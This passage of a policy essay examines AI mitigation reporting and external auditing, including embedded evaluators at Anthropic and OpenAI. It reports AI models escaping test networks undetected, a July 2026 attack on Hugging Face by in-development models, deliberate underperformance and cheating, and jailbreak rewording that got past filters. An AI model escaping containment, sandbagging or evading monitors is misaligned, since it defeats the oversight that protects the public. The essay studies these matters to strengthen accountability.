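SB 53 doesn't yet have that effect on mitigations. It penalises false statements and broken promises, but a company can avoid both by being vague. The law does make being specific less risky by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so an honest test result that later proves wrong shouldn't lead to a fine. But a plaintiff in another case could still use the same result to show that the company knew its safeguards were weak.

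The objection is therefore correct about laws that let each company choose what to promise. It is much weaker against a law that lists the figures every large provider must report, because leaving one out would be a violation and publishing it would not make a company stand out. Companies would still have a reason to avoid tests that might go badly, so the law would have to require the tests as well as the results.

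### What a mitigation report would contain

The table shows what such a list might include, filled in for Aldermoor's model Saltmarsh and for one risk.

| What the report gives | Aldermoor's entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Saltmarsh as released, and the experimental versions that staff tested without safeguards |
| Risk | Criminals use the model to write malicious software |
| Mitigations | Released version: refusal training and a filter. Experimental versions: an isolated network and monitoring |
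| Measured effect | The model complied with 410 of 500 test requests without safeguards and 15 with them |
| Residual risk | 60 of 500 after hired testers spent a week rewording the requests |
| Cost to users | The safeguards blocked 2% of legitimate security work |
| Decision | The limit, set before testing, was 75 of 500. The head of safety accepted the result of 60 |
| Containment | In 200 staged escapes from the test network, controls stopped 188. Monitoring caught 9 of the other 12, after a median of 14 minutes |
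| Incidents | 11 in six months. Aldermoor counts every case in which a model reached an outside system without permission |
| Changes | Staff retrained the filter in March, after testers found that it missed requests in Welsh |
| Withheld | The successful prompts and the filter's code, for security. The regulator has both |

SB 53 would let Aldermoor leave out most of these numbers. The EU code would require many of them, but only the AI Office would see the full version. Aldermoor could safely publish nearly all of the table. If it withheld an entry while fixing a weakness, the report would give a publication date for that entry.

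The decision row needs a limit that Aldermoor set in advance. Otherwise, the company could look at the result of 60 and then declare anything under 75 acceptable. The incident row needs a definition for the same reason. If OpenAI had published one, it would be much easier to judge whether the gap between 80 and 27 was due to concealment or a difference in counting.

Existing system cards omit the containment row more often than any other, and that row also needs a margin of error. Three of Aldermoor's 200 staged escapes went unnoticed, a rate of 1.5%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If experimental models made 1,000 real attempts in a year, Aldermoor should expect between 3 and 43 unnoticed escapes. The true number could be higher, because staff staging an escape may not think of everything a capable model would try.

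## Auditing: from contracted testers to embedded assessors, 2022 to 2026

Aldermoor, the invented provider, could fill in every row of that report with made-up numbers. An outside tester could repeat some of the tests, but could not find out how many escapes Aldermoor's monitoring had missed, or whether Aldermoor had set its limit before seeing the results. Answering those questions requires an audit, and before 2026 no foundation model provider had given outsiders enough access for one.

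### What an audit adds to a test

Aldermoor reported that 60 of 500 test requests got past Saltmarsh's safeguards, within its limit of 75. A tester might send 500 requests and report that 71 got through. An auditor has to decide whether Aldermoor's claim is true and whether Aldermoor kept to its own rule. This requires criteria (here, the limit of 75) and evidence beyond the test itself, such as dated records of when staff set the limit and logs of any test runs they left out. The auditor must also have nothing to gain from the answer, publish a judgement and say how confident they are in it.

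Financial auditors have standard terms for how confident they are and what they concluded. "Reasonable assurance" means high but not absolute confidence. "Limited assurance" means only that the auditor noticed nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. The opinion can be clean, qualified (sound except for a named problem), adverse, or a disclaimer, meaning the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide. AI evaluators have no shared terms, so when a system card mentions "external experts", a reader can't tell whether those experts would have given a clean opinion or a disclaimer.

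Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable, because so much depends on who chooses the auditors, what the auditors can see and what happens after they report. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this conclusion. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors hired and paid by factories tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when it was really higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

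### What each degree of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model responds to the auditor's questions | How it was trained, or what it does in situations the auditor didn't try |
| Model internals | Abilities that safety training has hidden, and weaknesses that ordinary prompts miss | Whether the company follows its own rules |
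| Records and staff | How the company trained, tested and monitored the model, and whether its public claims match its files | Anything the records leave out and staff don't mention |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors must at least be able to query the model, because a developer's documents aren't direct evidence of what a particular system does. Queries are also easy to repeat. The paper adds that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is hard to defend now that models often infer that they may be in a test.

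Queries are also a slow way to find rare failures. If an auditor sends 3,000 independent queries and sees no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail a million times a day.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With access to its weights and internal activity, auditors can find successful attacks by calculation instead of guesswork, and can retrain a copy to see whether the model still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which would help them decide where to look. They suggest that auditors could work on the company's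 premises or through a restricted connection, so the company would not have to hand over the weights.

People with only a customer's access still find many flaws, often at some legal risk, because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes that promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and a way to pass a report on to every provider whose models share the flaw. These measures would widen scrutiny, but outside testers would still have only a customer's access.

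Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in development, so testing the version OpenAI meant to release could not have caught them. Some of the risk also lies in a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the July attack is a fact.

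### From short tests to reviews of a company's reasoning

OpenAI has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, in 2025, it listed outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given testers early versions and release candidates of its o3 model, and that it worked with the US and British government institutes as well as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Government testers have some advantages over private ones, since they don't depend on a company for income and can handle classified information about weapons. But they too relied on agreements with the companies to get access before release.

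These tests were often rushed. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model, and believed that more effort would have elicited better performance. METR may therefore have underestimated the model's dangerous abilities. METR also warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage its risks, and it had never claimed that such testing amounted to auditing.

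Evaluators then began asking developers for information as well as access. For GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained and prepared the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Access to the model's written reasoning helped rule out deliberate underperformance and revealed many cases of cheating.

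Evaluators next reviewed a company's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. From February to March 2026, METR ran a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the omissions it identifies.

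In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. This was already close to an audit of one claim, although Anthropic still chose which evidence to send.

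### Proposals for a graded system

Outside assessments vary so much in depth that they are hard to compare, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Readers could use a level to judge how hard it would have been for a company to fool the auditor, which they can't judge from the phrase "externally tested". The highest levels aren't yet practical, and Brundage and colleagues call for technical work to make them so. They also examine the risks of having the audited company pay for the audit, and the alternatives.

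Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which its members should work. METR insists on the right to tell readers when a company has made it remove something and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Companies can still refuse evaluators access, but these rules let readers know when they do.

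### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started. Six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

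Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial part of these criteria. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, only access and free use of the models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish. Accenture meets the independence criteria less clearly because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

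In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism of METR's authority is the most serious, since a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave.

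### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, and checking whether OpenAI would notice.
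- **METR** is assessing misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

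Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They differ from METR's at Anthropic:

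| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None; free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Employee-like, by Anthropic's description | A handful of models and selected tests and records; "not comparable" to employee-like, by Transluce's |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
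| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements with OpenAI to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

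The most important condition is that Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, though it may examine at least one. Such models caused the July incident. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceptive and the released one was not, the board committee would learn both results, but the public would learn only the reassuring one. Transluce has disclosed the ban, so readers at least know that its report doesn't cover internal models.

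Apollo Research can publish two reports, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't use what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights like these "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. The protocols include waiting periods before publication, which OpenAI could use to fix a weakness or to delay bad news.

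Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The approved list is an obstacle because the person with the most awkward information is unlikely to be on it and may not want to speak if OpenAI has to be involved.

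### METR's November reports

None of OpenAI's assessors had reported by early December, so the best evidence on what such access achieves is METR's study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study began on 12 August, before the October announcement, and took eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

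METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), tested Anthropic's public statement in August that AI made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed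 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally compatible with 1.97, but it left out the doubt, which mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for accelerating research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

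METR found a gap between Anthropic's public and private reports because it could read both. Querying Claude could not have revealed the gap. Anthropic let METR publish the finding and later told British MPs that it broadly agreed with the conclusions of METR's main assessment.

This is good evidence that METR was willing to contradict its host, but it is a weaker test of METR's independence than it looks. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, so the main finding supported his public argument. It also was not bad news for a company preparing to sell shares. METR's independence would face a harder test if it found that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep on sale.

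### What readers could not check

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating.

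The main evidence left in public is a set of benchmark scores combined into an index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The table alone is consistent with almost any figure from a slight acceleration to a near-tripling, so METR's estimate of a factor of two depends on its judgement of evidence that readers can't see. METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

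The two "factors of two" also measure slightly different things. Anthropic's August figure compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's November figure compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, and Anthropic was already using some AI in that earlier period. An auditor working to agreed criteria would have had to choose one definition before starting.

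Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that rivals would benefit, is a fair objection to publishing the full report but a much weaker one to sharing it in confidence, provided the committee can keep it secure.

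### What the law requires

Laws require much less than the companies promised in the autumn. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a requirement. Providers that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider looked for evaluators and couldn't find any. They also promise not to retaliate against outsiders who test in good faith. The code doesn't require an audit of whether the company's report is true.

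The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. This is the strongest legal power of its kind because the company can't choose the experts.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved, so a developer that didn't involve any can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms, including social media, pay for an independent audit every year.

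### What financial auditing gets wrong

AI companies and their critics both look to financial auditing as an example. It is a mature system with much that AI lacks, including licensed auditors, common accounting rules and penalties for lying to an auditor, but its failures are just as instructive.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly about the balances. An AI assessor who sees only the records a company selects is in a similar position. The assessor also needs some evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a cloud supplier's logs of computing use or a victim's account of an incident, since Hugging Face knew of the July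 attack before OpenAI did.

Public oversight of financial auditors has not solved the problem of quality. The US board created after Enron inspects a sample of audits, chosen partly for their risk. It reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of their opinion. That doesn't mean 46% of the accounts were wrong, but the weak work would have gone unnoticed without the inspections, and no equivalent body inspects the work of AI evaluators.

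The bank examiners Amodei mentioned have powers that METR lacks, but even they don't always get banks to fix problems. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that Fed supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Auditing is limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a lack of money. METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, a small fraction of what a large provider spends on computing. But the same few organisations appear in nearly every agreement. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and anyone able to do this work could also take a job at the companies they assess. Larger accounting and consulting firms could supply staff, though many of them also sell AI services.

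AI models might do some of the auditing. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it check a draft of the August risk report for misleading statements and omissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by noting a conflict of interest. A model can search far more files than six people can, but having a company's own product review the company's assessment of that product is no substitute for an outside review. It is also odd that Claude could read Anthropic's Slack when none of OpenAI's human assessors can read OpenAI's.

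Protecting confidential information is a more serious problem, because every assessor with deep access is another target for thieves. METR had two near-misses in the first half of 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in March, and in May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff at the most restricted level refer to unreleased models by codename (METR, 2026). Keeping assessors on site with company equipment reduces the danger but lets the company control their tools.

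Audits can also give false assurance. Suppose that 80% of AI systems are acceptably safe, and that an audit passes 90% of the safe ones. If poor access means it also passes 60% of the unsafe ones, a pass raises the chance that a system is safe from 80% to only 86%. If better access cuts that 60% to 10%, a pass raises the chance to 97%. In either case, the company could announce that it had passed an independent audit. A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes customers or lawmakers less cautious. This is a good reason to publish the access terms with the verdict, as Transluce and METR do.

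### What is still missing

Nobody accredits AI auditors, so any organisation can call itself one, and a provider that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a more lenient one. Accreditation would need a body that checks auditors' skills, rechecks some of their work and can bar those who do it badly. Requiring accreditation too early could shut out the small nonprofits that have done most of the serious work so far.

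With agreed criteria, assessors would not each need to invent their own. A company's safety framework can be a starting point, but a vague one is easy to pass, as the dispute over OpenAI's coding model showed. Auditors need definitions of "incident" and "research acceleration", and a common scale for reporting their confidence.

Assessors and researchers have uneven legal protection. An embedded assessor works under a contract with the company, while an outside researcher may have only the company's promise not to sue. A law could protect both when they report serious danger to a regulator, and could protect employees who speak to an assessor without permission.

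METR and Transluce have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but donors could lose interest and a nonprofit can't easily grow to cover every provider. A levy on large developers, paid into a fund that also assigns the auditors, would come closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Companies could no longer choose their auditors, so they are unlikely to set up such a fund voluntarily.

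No law requires a provider to publish an auditor's opinion or an auditor to state what the company removed. METR had to negotiate the right to do the latter. A law could require publication of the opinion, the access the auditor had and a description of every redaction, and could require that the full report go to a regulator with the power to overrule unjustified redactions. Under such a law, Anthropic might still have kept its research data from rivals, but the regulator would have made the final decision about what the public could read.
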